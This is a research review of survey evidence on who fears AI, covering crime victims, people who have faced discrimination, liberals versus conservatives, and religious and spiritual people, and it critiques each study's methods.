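In July and August 2024, the Australian Institute of Criminology, a government research agency, asked 6,292 adult internet users about AI as part of its annual cybercrime survey. Voce, Voce and Morgan (2026), in *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes*, report that 51.5% were worried about AI being used to harm them, and 49.7% about falling victim to a crime involving AI. Only 18.7% thought they were likely to become victims of such a crime within twelve months. These figures are about misuse of AI, not about systems escaping control.

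Many more people worried about AI-enabled crime than expected to suffer it soon. Most of the bulletin's breakdowns by age, gender and parenthood cover perceived risk rather than worry. Respondents were asked whether they thought each of eighteen misuses of AI was common in Australia, and whether it was likely to target them or someone they knew. Location tracking ranked highest on both questions.

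Men rated several misuses of AI as more likely than women did. For instance, 40.0% of men and 34.7% of women thought AI bots would probably spam, abuse or harass them or someone they knew. Clearer Thinking's finding on gender was about concern rather than likelihood, so the two findings don't conflict.

Older people were less likely than younger ones to think that many of these crimes were common, but more likely to expect to be targets. Among those aged 50 and over, 50.3% thought that someone would use AI to track them or a person they knew, compared with 37.0% of those under 35. Among people aged 25 to 49, parents with children at home gave higher estimates than people without children at home for location tracking and for three kinds of sexual or labour exploitation, including the grooming of children. The gaps were about 5 to 10 points.

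People who used many AI apps were less worried. Among those who had used more than three in the past year, 21.9% disagreed that they were worried about AI harming them, compared with 15.0% to 16.7% of people who had used fewer or none. Similarly, 40.5% of the heavier users disagreed that they were likely to become victims within a year, compared with 26.4% to 30.2% of the others. Voce and colleagues leave open whether familiarity reassures people or frightened people avoid AI. They also cite earlier research in which confident internet users and frequent users of online platforms were more likely to fall victim to cybercrime. Any comparison of victims with non-victims would need to account for confidence and frequency of use.

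Voce and colleagues report how common fear of AI-enabled crime is, but they do not compare past victims with other people, so their bulletin does not show whether victims are more afraid.

The institute seems to have the data to answer this question, because the same annual survey covers respondents' experiences of cybercrime. About one respondent in five reported that someone had compromised their financial accounts in the previous year. If that share also holds among the 6,292, comparing these victims with everyone else would give a margin of error of about 3 points before weighting. That is precise enough to detect a moderate gap. For online stalking and harassment, which 2.9% had experienced, the margin would be about 7 points.

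The best-known American survey of fears, run by Chapman University, is less suited to the question. It covers both crime and technology, but the AI item in *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025) is about AI replacing people in the workforce, which frightened 49.2% of Americans. Comparing crime victims with others on that item would reveal more about job insecurity than about fear of misuse or takeover. A link between fear of crime and fear of AI would not help either, since many people who fear crime have never been victims of it.

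### Discrimination and distrust of AI

Researchers have tested the link between discrimination and worry about AI more directly than the link between crime and worry about AI. Discrimination is not always illegal, but like crime it is a harm that people suffer from others, often from institutions that are supposed to serve them.

Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,039 US adults in June and July 2023, using a panel built from a random sample of the population. Most people (57.7%) had little trust in their health care system to make sure an AI tool would not harm them.

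Patients who had experienced discrimination while seeking care had 0.57 times the odds of trusting the system on this point (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.81). If 44 in 100 patients who had not experienced discrimination trusted the system, about 31 in 100 otherwise similar patients who had experienced it would. Patients who had experienced discrimination also had lower odds of trusting the system to use AI responsibly (odds ratio 0.66, 0.48 to 0.92).

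The regression controlled for sex, age, race and ethnicity, education, income, insurance, health literacy, scores on a test of AI knowledge, and general trust in the health care system. A patient treated unfairly by a doctor may come to distrust the whole system, and the 0.57 leaves out any effect that works through that distrust, so the full effect could be larger. Distrustful patients may also be quicker to see discrimination in a doctor's behaviour, and a single survey cannot rule this out.

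Nong and Platt measured trust in an institution, not fear of AI. Their result supports the idea that bad treatment makes people doubt those who are meant to protect them, but a patient could doubt a hospital's competence with AI without fearing AI elsewhere.

A much larger survey found almost no difference worldwide. For Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), Gallup interviewed 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories. It described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own" and asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. This wording is closer to loss of control than most because it describes machines that decide for themselves, but someone who answers "mostly harm" may be thinking of unemployment.

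| Share who said AI would "mostly harm" people | Had experienced discrimination | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| World | 35% | 32% |
| Norway | 26% | 14% |
| Denmark | 26% | 15% |
| Sweden | 21% | 11% |

The worldwide gap of 3 points arises mainly because people who had experienced discrimination were more likely to have an opinion. They were also slightly more likely to say that AI would mostly help (35%, compared with 33%). Among people who chose either help or harm, 50% of those who had experienced discrimination chose harm, compared with 49% of those who had not.

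In 16 countries, including the three Scandinavian ones, the gap was at least 10 points. Lloyd's Register Foundation attributes the Scandinavian gaps more to discrimination over race, nationality or skin colour than to gender discrimination. These comparisons do not adjust for other traits, so they may partly reflect differences in age, income or religion between minorities and the majority. China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are missing because Gallup could not ask about discrimination there.

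The link was clearer for misuse of personal data. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People who have experienced discrimination have stronger views on AI and online data use* reports that 42% of internet users who had experienced no discrimination were very worried about the theft of their personal information online, compared with 46% of those who had experienced one form of discrimination and 54% of those who had experienced two or more. This steady rise is consistent with discrimination causing worry. However, worry about data theft was also highest in some of the poorest regions, so the rise could reflect where people live if discrimination is more common there too.

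Some studies compare groups that often face discrimination without asking whether each person has experienced it. University of Michigan's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 742 people in which women, gender minorities and disabled people had more negative attitudes to AI in general. The researchers point to evidence that AI systems often misclassify transgender and disabled people or discriminate against them. This is a plausible explanation, but testing it would require asking respondents whether this had happened to them.

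### Victims of deepfakes

People harmed by someone using AI are the most obvious group to study, but surveys include few of them. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) cites a 2019 survey of 6,109 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, in which 14.1% had experienced abuse involving deepfakes or other digitally altered images. That figure is probably high largely because the definition is so broad. Voce and colleagues cite a survey of 1,651 Australian adults in which only 3.7% said that someone had created, posted or threatened to post deepfake pornography of them. That is about 60 people, too few to detect a difference in worry unless it is large.

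Researchers have tended to interview victims in depth. *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, by Zhang, Xian and Schuab, reports interviews with seven people about their experience of deepfake fraud. Most had thought of deepfakes as entertainment and underestimated the danger. Victims described becoming hypervigilant in their digital communication afterwards. If they remember their earlier attitudes correctly, they became worried after the fraud, which a survey at one point in time cannot establish. But seven people who agreed to talk about a fraud are not representative of victims, and the study had no comparison group.

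*There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) examines what victims of sexual deepfakes go through and whether the abuse causes distinct harms. Victims who were severely harmed have good reason to fear it will happen again, but we can't infer from this what they think about AI systems that act on their own.

### From fear of misuse to fear of losing control

Crime victims learn mainly about other people from the experience. So if fraud victims had to choose whether humans using AI or autonomous AI agents worry them more, as in Quinnipiac's question, they might choose humans more often than other people do, even if they fear both more than others do.

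People who worry about one AI risk also tend to worry about others (the average correlation in Clearer Thinking's study was 0.48). Suppose that being a victim raises fear of AI misuse by 0.17 standard deviations, about the size of the gap in Cook and colleagues' study of cybercrime. If being a victim affected fear of superintelligence only through this general tendency, victims would be about 0.08 standard deviations more afraid of superintelligence (0.17 × 0.48). An 80% chance of detecting a difference that small would require more than 5,000 respondents, even if a third of them were victims, and Clearer Thinking's study had 403.

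Being a victim of crime could be more strongly linked to concern about losing control of AI if crime mainly damages trust in institutions. Someone who has concluded that banks, police and regulators don't protect anyone has some reason to doubt that these institutions will keep control of AI. If so, victims should fear both misuse and loss of control more than other people, and much of the difference should disappear when researchers hold trust in those institutions constant. If crime instead raises worry mainly through vivid memories, a victim of voice-cloning fraud should be unusually afraid of that kind of fraud but about as afraid of AI takeover as anyone else.

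## Are liberals or conservatives more worried, and has that changed?

In September 2026, American liberals were much more likely than conservatives to be concerned that AI would end humanity. In 2023, the two groups had been almost equally likely to be concerned. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers had found that conservatives were more averse to AI than liberals, but those researchers had asked about relying on AI for particular tasks, not about losing control of it.

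### Conservatives' reluctance to rely on AI

*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) reports five online studies. The first had 400 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They read a short introduction to AI, which included a warning that it might outsmart humans, develop its own goals and hurt people. They then rated from 0 to 100 how risky it would be to rely on AI for medical tasks, for driving a car and in general, and how comfortable they would feel doing so. They also rated how conservative they were socially, fiscally and overall.

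Socially conservative participants were less comfortable with AI. With age, gender, income and education held constant, people one standard deviation more conservative were on average 0.13 standard deviations less comfortable with AI for medical tasks, 0.19 less comfortable with driverless cars and 0.15 less comfortable with AI in general. Conservatism by itself explained between 1% and 4% of the variation in comfort.

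Castelo and Ward propose that conservatives are less comfortable with AI because they are more sensitive to threats and therefore see more risk in it. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables a third can account for. Perceived risk accounted for about two thirds of the link between conservatism and discomfort for medical tasks, and about four fifths for driverless cars. But asking how risky it is to rely on a driverless car is almost the same as asking how comfortable someone would be relying on one, and the two answers were closely related (β = −0.76), so the analysis may have measured one attitude twice. Castelo and Ward also note that their data are correlational and fit other explanations.

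If conservatives are reacting to risk, they should differ from liberals most when a mistake would be serious. In the second study, 417 people rated how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks. Conservatism predicted slightly less trust for consequential tasks (β = −0.04) and made no clear difference for trivial ones (β = −0.01). The consequential tasks ranged from diagnosing disease to recommending a gift, which may have diluted the effect. The p-value for these tasks (below 0.001) looks too small, because the regression seems to have treated each person's ratings as if they came from different people.

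The third study is more convincing. Castelo and Ward randomly assigned 502 people to consider AI either driving a car or recommending music. Conservatives saw more risk than liberals did when the AI was driving (β = 0.27), but not when it was recommending music (β = 0.04).

None of this measured fear of AI takeover. Castelo and Ward limited their research to specific uses of AI rather than hypothetical systems with human-like abilities in every area. Someone can refuse to ride in a driverless car, for example, simply because it might crash. The closest question to takeover asked about the risk of relying on AI in general, and participants answered it after reading that AI might turn on humans. Of the three risk ratings in the first study, only this one had no significant link to conservatism (β = 0.08, p = 0.11).

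### The change since 2023

YouGov's polls on human extinction come closer to measuring concern about loss of control, though they also include some fear of misuse. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 US adults told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might wipe out humanity. Critics suspected that earlier questions in the poll had primed people to worry, so YouGov changed those questions, listed eight other possible causes of extinction, and asked another 1,000 people. Again, 46% were concerned.

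Liberals have become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, because their concern rose while conservatives' barely changed. In YouGov polling, the share who were concerned went from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026 among liberals, and from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

A shift this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each poll had only 1,000 respondents, including 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be about 11 points before weighting. But the 3-point gap in 2023 could easily be noise in a poll of that size.

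YouGov surveyed separate samples rather than following the same people, so some of the change could come from people starting or ceasing to call themselves liberal. Such switching could not plausibly explain most of the change. If the liberals of 2023 had not changed their minds, a third of liberals in 2026 would have to be new to the label, and all of these newcomers would have to be concerned.

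The figures are not adjusted for other traits either. Liberals are younger on average, and in April 2023 adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 64 to be concerned about AI ending humanity. Conservatives may therefore have been further ahead of liberals of the same age in 2023 than the raw figures show.

Party affiliation only partly matches ideology, since some Democrats are moderates and some conservatives are independents. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in a poll for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September. The question covered any risk, from scams to extinction. Politico's poll a week earlier counted everyone who saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and it found a gap of only 10 points between Harris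 and Trump voters, compared with 24 between Democrats and Republicans in YouGov's. Democrats and Republicans may disagree more about how serious the danger is than about whether it exists.

Conservatives' concern about extinction from AI barely differed between 2023 and 2026, but Republicans' general concern about AI fell. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that since 2021, Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats felt this way. By June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults, the share had fallen 9 points to 50% among Republicans and risen 5 points to 51% among Democrats.

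By early 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to have at least two more specific worries. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) surveyed 2,177 adult citizens in February and March and found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about the danger that technology of any kind would end the human race. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey from the same weeks, 50% of employed Democrats, 41% of employed independents and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI.

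| Date | Worry | Pollster | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 46% | 59% |
| 2023 | AI ending humanity | YouGov | 42% | 45% |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 51% | 50% |
| February–March 2026 | Any technology ending humanity | YouGov | 46% | 37% |
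| February–March 2026 | Losing work to AI (employed people) | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 50% | 32% |
| September 2026 | AI ending humanity | YouGov | 61% | 44% |
| September 2026 | AI risks "very serious" | YouGov | 53% | 29% |

### Why an October 2025 survey found no difference

Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey found no clear link between conservatism and average concern about AI, but YouGov found a 17-point gap less than a year later. The timing probably explains much of the difference. Pew found Republicans and Democrats equally concerned about AI in general in June 2025, so Clearer Thinking may have surveyed people around the time Democrats were becoming more concerned than Republicans.

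In February and March, before the alarming news of September 2026, Democrats were already 9 points ahead in concern about extinction from technology, so the news cannot be the whole reason for the later gap. The news may have widened the gap, but the two results can't be compared directly because the earlier question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons.

Clearer Thinking also used a different measure from YouGov's, the average of sixteen worries. Its one item on superintelligence is more comparable to YouGov's question. Travis M. listed no correlation between that item and any measure of conservatism, but listed only correlations above 0.15. If liberals, moderates and conservatives each made up a third of the population, and moderates' level of concern was halfway between the other two groups', YouGov's 17-point gap would correspond to a correlation of about 0.14. A gap as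 large as the one in September 2026 could therefore have existed in October 2025 without being listed.

### Party leaders, the government and the companies

Castelo and Ward's explanation does not fit the later figures. A lasting sensitivity to threat cannot by itself explain why conservatives stopped being more worried than liberals within a few years. The explanation also implies that the gap should be largest when the stakes are highest, as they are with human extinction. It may still hold for driverless cars.

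A more promising explanation is that politicians have changed what they say. Political scientists call a signal of where a party stands a "party cue", and voters can adopt the party's position without studying the issue. According to *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*, a commentary in the political magazine Compact, left-wing figures are now more likely to call for moratoria on AI development, while the Trump administration has mostly let companies go ahead. Voters who followed these cues would diverge in how much they worry about AI.

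Conservatives, however, were as concerned about extinction in 2026 as in 2023, even though the cue from the White House should have made them less concerned. One possible reason is that Republican politicians disagree about AI. The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, found that voters agreed more strongly with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen. It also found that Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes a poll in which majorities of both parties favoured a government review of advanced models.

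Conservatives may also have become less worried and then more worried again, leaving their overall figure unchanged. Among all Americans, concern about AI ending humanity was 46% in April 2023, but YouGov (2025) recorded 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025. Another possibility is that the news increased conservatives' worry while their leaders' optimism offset the increase.

Independents are closer to Democrats than to Republicans in their worry about AI. In September 2026, they were 8 points less likely than Democrats and 16 points more likely than Republicans to call AI risks very serious. In April, Fox News (2026) polled 1,001 registered voters and found that 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable view of AI. If Democratic leaders had alarmed only their own voters, independents should look more like Republicans. The polls fit better with a general rise in worry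 that Republicans mostly did not share. This is weak evidence, because many independents lean towards a party, and independents also differ from party members in age and other traits.

In Fox's poll, voters preferred the Democrats on AI by 51% to 46%, a lead within the margin of error. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that independents were siding with the Democrats on AI by late September. If voters became more aware of the parties' positions over the summer, party cues could have had more effect in September than in spring. However, voters can prefer a party's approach to AI without fearing AI.

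Americans may also worry less about AI when their own party runs the government. This would especially affect concern about loss of control, since people who trust the authorities have more reason to think that someone will restrain a dangerous system. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats evidently do not distrust regulators in general, since 54% of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 33% of Republicans.

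The timing only partly supports this explanation. Republicans' general concern about AI fell between 2023 and 2025, which would make sense if a Republican president reassured them. But Democrats' general concern rose from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, while a Democrat was president. The release of ChatGPT during those two years may have outweighed any reassurance.

In the American data, the effect of party cues is hard to separate from the effect of which party governs, because the administration that took office in January 2025 was also the main source of optimistic cues about AI for Republicans. Researchers could distinguish the two effects if a Democrat won the presidency in 2028 and Democratic leaders kept warning about AI. Democrats should then stay worried if they follow cues, but become less worried if their concern depends on who governs.

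Distrust of technology companies is another possible cause. Castelo and Ward could not rule out that conservatives disliked AI because they disliked its makers, such as Google and Facebook, which critics often accused of hostility to conservative views. Even if that was true then, Republicans now seem to trust companies with AI more than others do. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 35% of Republicans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, compared with 27% of all Americans.

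However, Republicans' trust had fallen from 41% in 2025, the largest drop in any political group. If distrust of companies were the main source of fear, conservatives should have become more worried over that year. YouGov's comparison of 2023 with 2026 doesn't isolate that year, so it can't show whether they did. Also, Gallup's question is about businesses that use AI, such as banks and shops. Someone might trust those businesses but distrust the few companies that build the most advanced systems.

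### Different reasons for worry

Liberals and conservatives may be worried about different things. In Clearer Thinking's survey, conservatives were less concerned about inequality and bias. *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) summarises a 2023 study by Gerlich in which people on the right tended to focus on cultural threats and loss of control, and people on the left on workers' rights and inequality. Gerlich's finding suggests that conservatives would fear takeover more, but YouGov found the opposite in 2026.

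These findings may fit together because liberals first turned against AI for other reasons, and their dislike then spread to the question about extinction. Clearer Thinking found that people who have one worry about AI tend to have others, so a person who becomes angry about job losses may also give a gloomier answer about human survival. The early 2026 polls are consistent with this, because the parties were 18 points apart on losing work to AI but only 9 points apart on extinction from technology. However, the samples and questions differed, and only workers answered the question on jobs.

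The environment could have played a similar part. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports a 2025 poll by an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about the environmental impact of every industry in the poll, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

Beliefs about AI and the economy already follow political lines. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey by Sophie Borwein and colleagues of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians. The researchers asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis to sort respondents into four groups by their beliefs. People who saw AI as a threat tended to favour delaying or stopping job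 losses, including by banning some automated systems. More optimistic people preferred retraining and financial help for workers who change industries.

Borwein and colleagues warn that politicians could exploit these divisions. A single survey cannot show whether people chose a party that matched their beliefs about AI or took those beliefs from their party. The questions also did not cover loss of control.

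### Experiments on cues and framing

A survey experiment that varies party leaders' positions on losing control of AI could show whether leaders influence their supporters' fear, but nobody appears to have published one. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two such experiments on trade policy, randomly varying which parties supported a hypothetical free trade agreement. People who learned that their own party opposed the agreement, or that the opposing party supported it, became significantly less supportive.

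If fear of AI works the same way, a warning from Democratic leaders could make Republicans less worried. But most people have no detailed opinion of a hypothetical trade agreement, so a party's endorsement is unusually useful to them. Fear that AI will end humanity may be harder to change.

An experiment on AI would have to be large. Suppose researchers showed conservatives a warning about loss of control, told half of them that it came from a Republican senator and the other half that it came from a scientist, and then asked whether they were concerned. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, they would need almost 1,600 conservatives in each half, which is more than a typical national poll includes.

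Castelo and Ward tried a related approach to make conservatives more favourable to AI in health care. They randomly assigned 400 people to read either that AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, a purity argument meant to appeal to conservatives, or that it would give everyone fairer access to care. The purity argument made little difference to conservatives' support but lowered liberals' support from 7.90 to 7.07. That comparison included only 54 conservatives, so it could have missed a small or moderate effect on them.

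Castelo and Ward tried again with 188 conservatives and added appeals to tradition and patriotism. Average support was 6.23 with the conservative arguments and 6.26 with the liberal ones. They suggest that the arguments might work better coming from a trusted conservative source, which a party-cue experiment would test.

Another experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, was due to run from 21 August to 1 November 2026. Under its design, participants say what they expect from AI and are then randomly assigned to think about different aspects of their identity, such as their economic position. They divide $100 among organisations that deal with different consequences of AI, and say which policies they support on inequality, retraining, national security and discrimination. The experiment could show whether identity changes which harms people care about, but it doesn't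 directly measure fear of losing control to AI.

### Outside the United States

In the German government's June 2023 telephone survey, voting intention explained none of the variation in fear that AI would become uncontrollable. This is the most direct evidence on politics and loss of control from outside the United States. But American liberals and conservatives were also almost equally worried in 2023, so the survey does not show that the gap between them is unique to the United States. A German survey from 2026 would be a much better test.

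Latin American surveys cover a longer period but measure worry about jobs. Cremaschi and colleagues analysed answers from 48,403 people in 16 countries, using the Latinobarómetro surveys of 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2023. Overall, 63% agreed or strongly agreed that AI or robots would take jobs. Education and political orientation were the most consistent predictors of this fear. People on the left were more afraid in the earlier years, but this difference later became less consistent and in some cases reversed.

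The change in Latin America fits the idea that people worry less when their own side governs. Between late 2018 and early 2023, left-wing presidents took office in Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Brazil. Cremaschi and colleagues did not test this explanation, which could be done by checking whether the left's fear fell more in those four countries than in the rest of the region.

Changes in the question could instead explain the shift. The 2017 survey asked whether AI and robots would destroy more jobs than they create. The 2018 survey asked whether robots would take the respondent's job or a relative's, and the later ones asked whether robots would take the respondent's own job within ten years. Nobody strongly disagreed in 2018, but more than 12% did in 2020 and 2023, so the answer options or their coding may also have changed. People on the left might be more inclined to agree that automation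 harms workers in general, which the 2017 question implied, without being more afraid for their own jobs.

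## Do religious and spiritual people worry more?

Religious people tend to view AI more negatively than non-religious people, but nobody appears to have shown that they are more afraid of losing control of it. In some studies, they are more willing to use AI. Researchers have measured different attitudes and have often mixed religiosity with spirituality, denomination or belief that the world will soon end, which partly explains why these findings seem to conflict.

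### Religiosity

*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys that link religiosity to negative attitudes to AI. The first measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. The second measured how much 411 religious Americans saw AI as a threat. Because everyone in the American sample was religious, that survey can compare devout believers with less devout ones, but not with atheists. Both surveys measured general concern about AI rather than fear of losing control to it.

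*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) found that religious people around the world and in the United States were less favourable to automation (robots and AI) than non-religious people, even with their opinion of science held constant. A general dislike of science therefore does not seem to explain the difference.

Yet religious people consult AI more on moral questions. Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (2026). Participants rated how often they prayed and attended services, and how often they asked an AI chatbot for moral advice, from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). Religious practice and seeking advice had a correlation of 0.31 in the first survey and 0.33 in the second, so practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation. In both surveys,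 each extra point on the religious practice scale went with an extra 0.30 points on the advice scale, after controlling for age, education, income, social status and politics.

The main reason seems to be that religious people ask everyone for moral advice more often. Zheng and colleagues also measured how often participants consulted thirteen sources that were neither religious nor AI. Holding this constant reduced the unadjusted link from 0.32 to 0.06 in the first survey and from 0.36 to 0.12 in the second. Part of the drop may reflect some participants' habit of choosing high numbers, since all the frequency questions used the same scale. Neither survey measured worry, and someone who asks a chatbot for advice every day can still fear what a more powerful system might do.

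Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, used experiments to test whether thinking about God makes people more willing to accept a machine's recommendation. They proposed that it does so by reminding people how small humans are. But Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, closely repeated the five online experiments and found much weaker evidence. Four of the effects they found, expressed as correlations, were between 0.00 and 0.03, according to FORRT's entry on the 2023 paper in an online atlas of replications.

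Moore and colleagues did not repeat the three other experiments. Karataş and Cutright also found support in data on 53,563 people in 21 countries and their use of automated financial advisers. Those data are correlational, so they cannot replace the experiments that failed. For now there is little reason to believe that thinking about God makes people accept AI more, and the experiments did not test fear of AI.

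### Spirituality

Of these traits, only spirituality has a measured link to something close to fear of AI takeover. In Clearer Thinking's survey, which nobody seems to have repeated, it had a correlation of 0.20 with worry about superintelligence.

Most researchers ask only about religiosity, so any link they find between religiosity and worry may partly reflect spirituality. If religiosity and spirituality correlate at 0.6, spirituality correlates with worry about superintelligence at 0.20, and only spirituality affects that worry, then religiosity would still correlate with it at about 0.12 (0.6 × 0.20).

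One possible explanation is that spiritual people more readily see a mind in things. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which religion and spirituality were strongly associated with seeing the world as "alive". Someone with that outlook may find it easier to imagine an AI system with its own aims. This explanation would also fit Clearer Thinking's finding that spiritual people worried more about the suffering of AI systems.

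Two experiments by Grundke et al. (2024), with 391 and 617 participants, provide some evidence against this explanation. Participants read about a robot that either had or lacked complex, human-like mental abilities. Their tendency to see human qualities in non-human things did not significantly affect how much they disliked the robot with the complex mind. However, the experiments measured dislike of a robot in a story, which is different from fear that nobody could stop it.

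### Belief that the world will soon end

Nearly a third of Americans believe the world will end within their lifetime, according to a survey of 1,409 people that the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues describe in *End of world beliefs are common*. They developed their questions in six pilot studies with 2,079 people. The questions cover how near the end is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much influence a person has over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

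Billet and colleagues then asked about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks to humanity. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought the end of the world was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risk and supported more extreme action to prevent it. People who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support preventive measures.

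The link with perceived risk is partly built into the questions. Someone who says that humans will soon end the world already considers some man-made danger very serious, so it would be odd for them to rate every global risk as low. The result on divine control is more informative, because a believer in prophecy could logically support prevention or reject it. The technological category is broader than AI, so these results do not show how afraid anyone is of AI takeover in particular.

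People who expect the apocalypse to bring a better world may think AI is likely to end humanity without being afraid of it. Billet told DW, the German broadcaster, that people who believe they have a role to play in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the evidence linking end-times belief to climate attitudes as mixed, and cites a study of mostly young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse as a possible renewal.

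### Denomination

No published poll appears to compare fear of losing control of AI across denominations. Ordinary surveys include too few members of smaller faiths for such a comparison. For example, the 348 people in Zheng and colleagues' first survey included 203 Christians, four Jews and four Muslims.

Fel and Kozak (2025) compared emotions towards AI among broader groups. Christians' feelings were moderate and slightly more positive than negative. Non-Christian believers felt somewhat more strongly in both directions, and non-believers had the most varied and intense emotions. If non-believers include both enthusiasts and badly frightened people, comparing averages could hide that non-believers are overrepresented among the most worried.

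Polls of American Christians mostly cover worries about faith itself. Christianity Daily's *94% of Pastors Worry AI May Misinterpret the Bible, Study Finds* (2026) reports research by the Barna Group, a US religion research firm. In that research, 94% of pastors, 83% of practising Christians and 74% of all adults were concerned that AI could misinterpret Scripture. The 9-point difference between practising Christians and all adults is small for a question about Christians' own holy book, although it slightly understates the gap with everyone else because the 74% includes practising Christians. Many Americans who rarely read the Bible evidently say they are concerned when a pollster suggests this harm, so high figures on such questions are weak evidence of a distinctively religious fear.

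Christians who worry about AI often use it anyway, according to Christian Daily International's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* (2026). In another Barna study, 48% of practising Christians trusted AI to help them grow spiritually, according to Christianity Daily's *Barna Survey Finds Nearly Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI* (2026). These results fit Zheng and colleagues' finding that devout people turn to chatbots more, and they show why whether people use AI is a poor measure of how safe they think it is.

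### AI with feelings of its own

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about AI that can feel and perceive things from its own point of view. The AI researchers had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 6.2% of those who received an invitation took part. Respondents rated their religiosity from 1 to 7. The regressions controlled for age, gender, left–right politics and use of generative AI.

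More religious members of the public were more supportive of regulating such AI now and of banning it, while more religious AI researchers were more likely to agree that governments should encourage its development and deployment. These findings don't directly contradict each other, since the statements differ and a person could want governments both to encourage a technology and to regulate it.

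These questions were about sentience, not takeover. Someone might support a ban because the AI could suffer, because creating minds seems wrong, or because a machine with desires might be dangerous. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these motives. The statement closest to loss of control was that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. In the public sample, 59% agreed and 14% disagreed. People who often used generative AI were less likely to agree, but Dreksler and colleagues mention no link with religiosity.

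The links with religiosity could also be due to chance. Dreksler and colleagues call these regressions exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. Fourteen statements and two samples make 28 tests of religiosity, and they describe three significant results. If religiosity had no influence and the tests were independent, three or more would reach significance about one time in six. Each respondent also saw only seven of the fourteen statements, which left about 360 members of the public and 250 researchers per statement.

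Nationality might explain the result among researchers. The regression did not control for country, and the religious researchers may more often have come from countries where people view AI favourably.

### Does AI make people less religious?

Jackson and colleagues argue that AI and robots weaken religion. People have long turned to prayer and ritual for practical help, such as curing an illness or predicting the weather, and they may need religion less if machines seem able to provide that help.

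The first analysis covered 68 countries from 2006 to 2019. Religiosity fell by about 3% per decade in countries with many industrial robots (one standard deviation above average) and barely changed in countries with few. Wealth, population size and other technology did not account for the difference. A similar pattern appeared across 110 American metropolitan areas.

In a New Zealand study of 69,021 people that ran for eleven years, people whose jobs were one standard deviation more exposed to AI had 0.55 times the odds of believing in God. Exposure was measured by how important programming was in each occupation, so it includes much work unrelated to AI. Programmers may also have been less religious before choosing their careers. Among people who took part at least six times, the association was weaker for changes in the same person over time (odds ratio 0.98) than for differences between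 people (0.93).

The fourth study followed 238 employees of an Indonesian company that was introducing AI. Those who worked with AI more were less religious at the next survey, even after Jackson and colleagues controlled for their earlier religiosity (β = −0.19).

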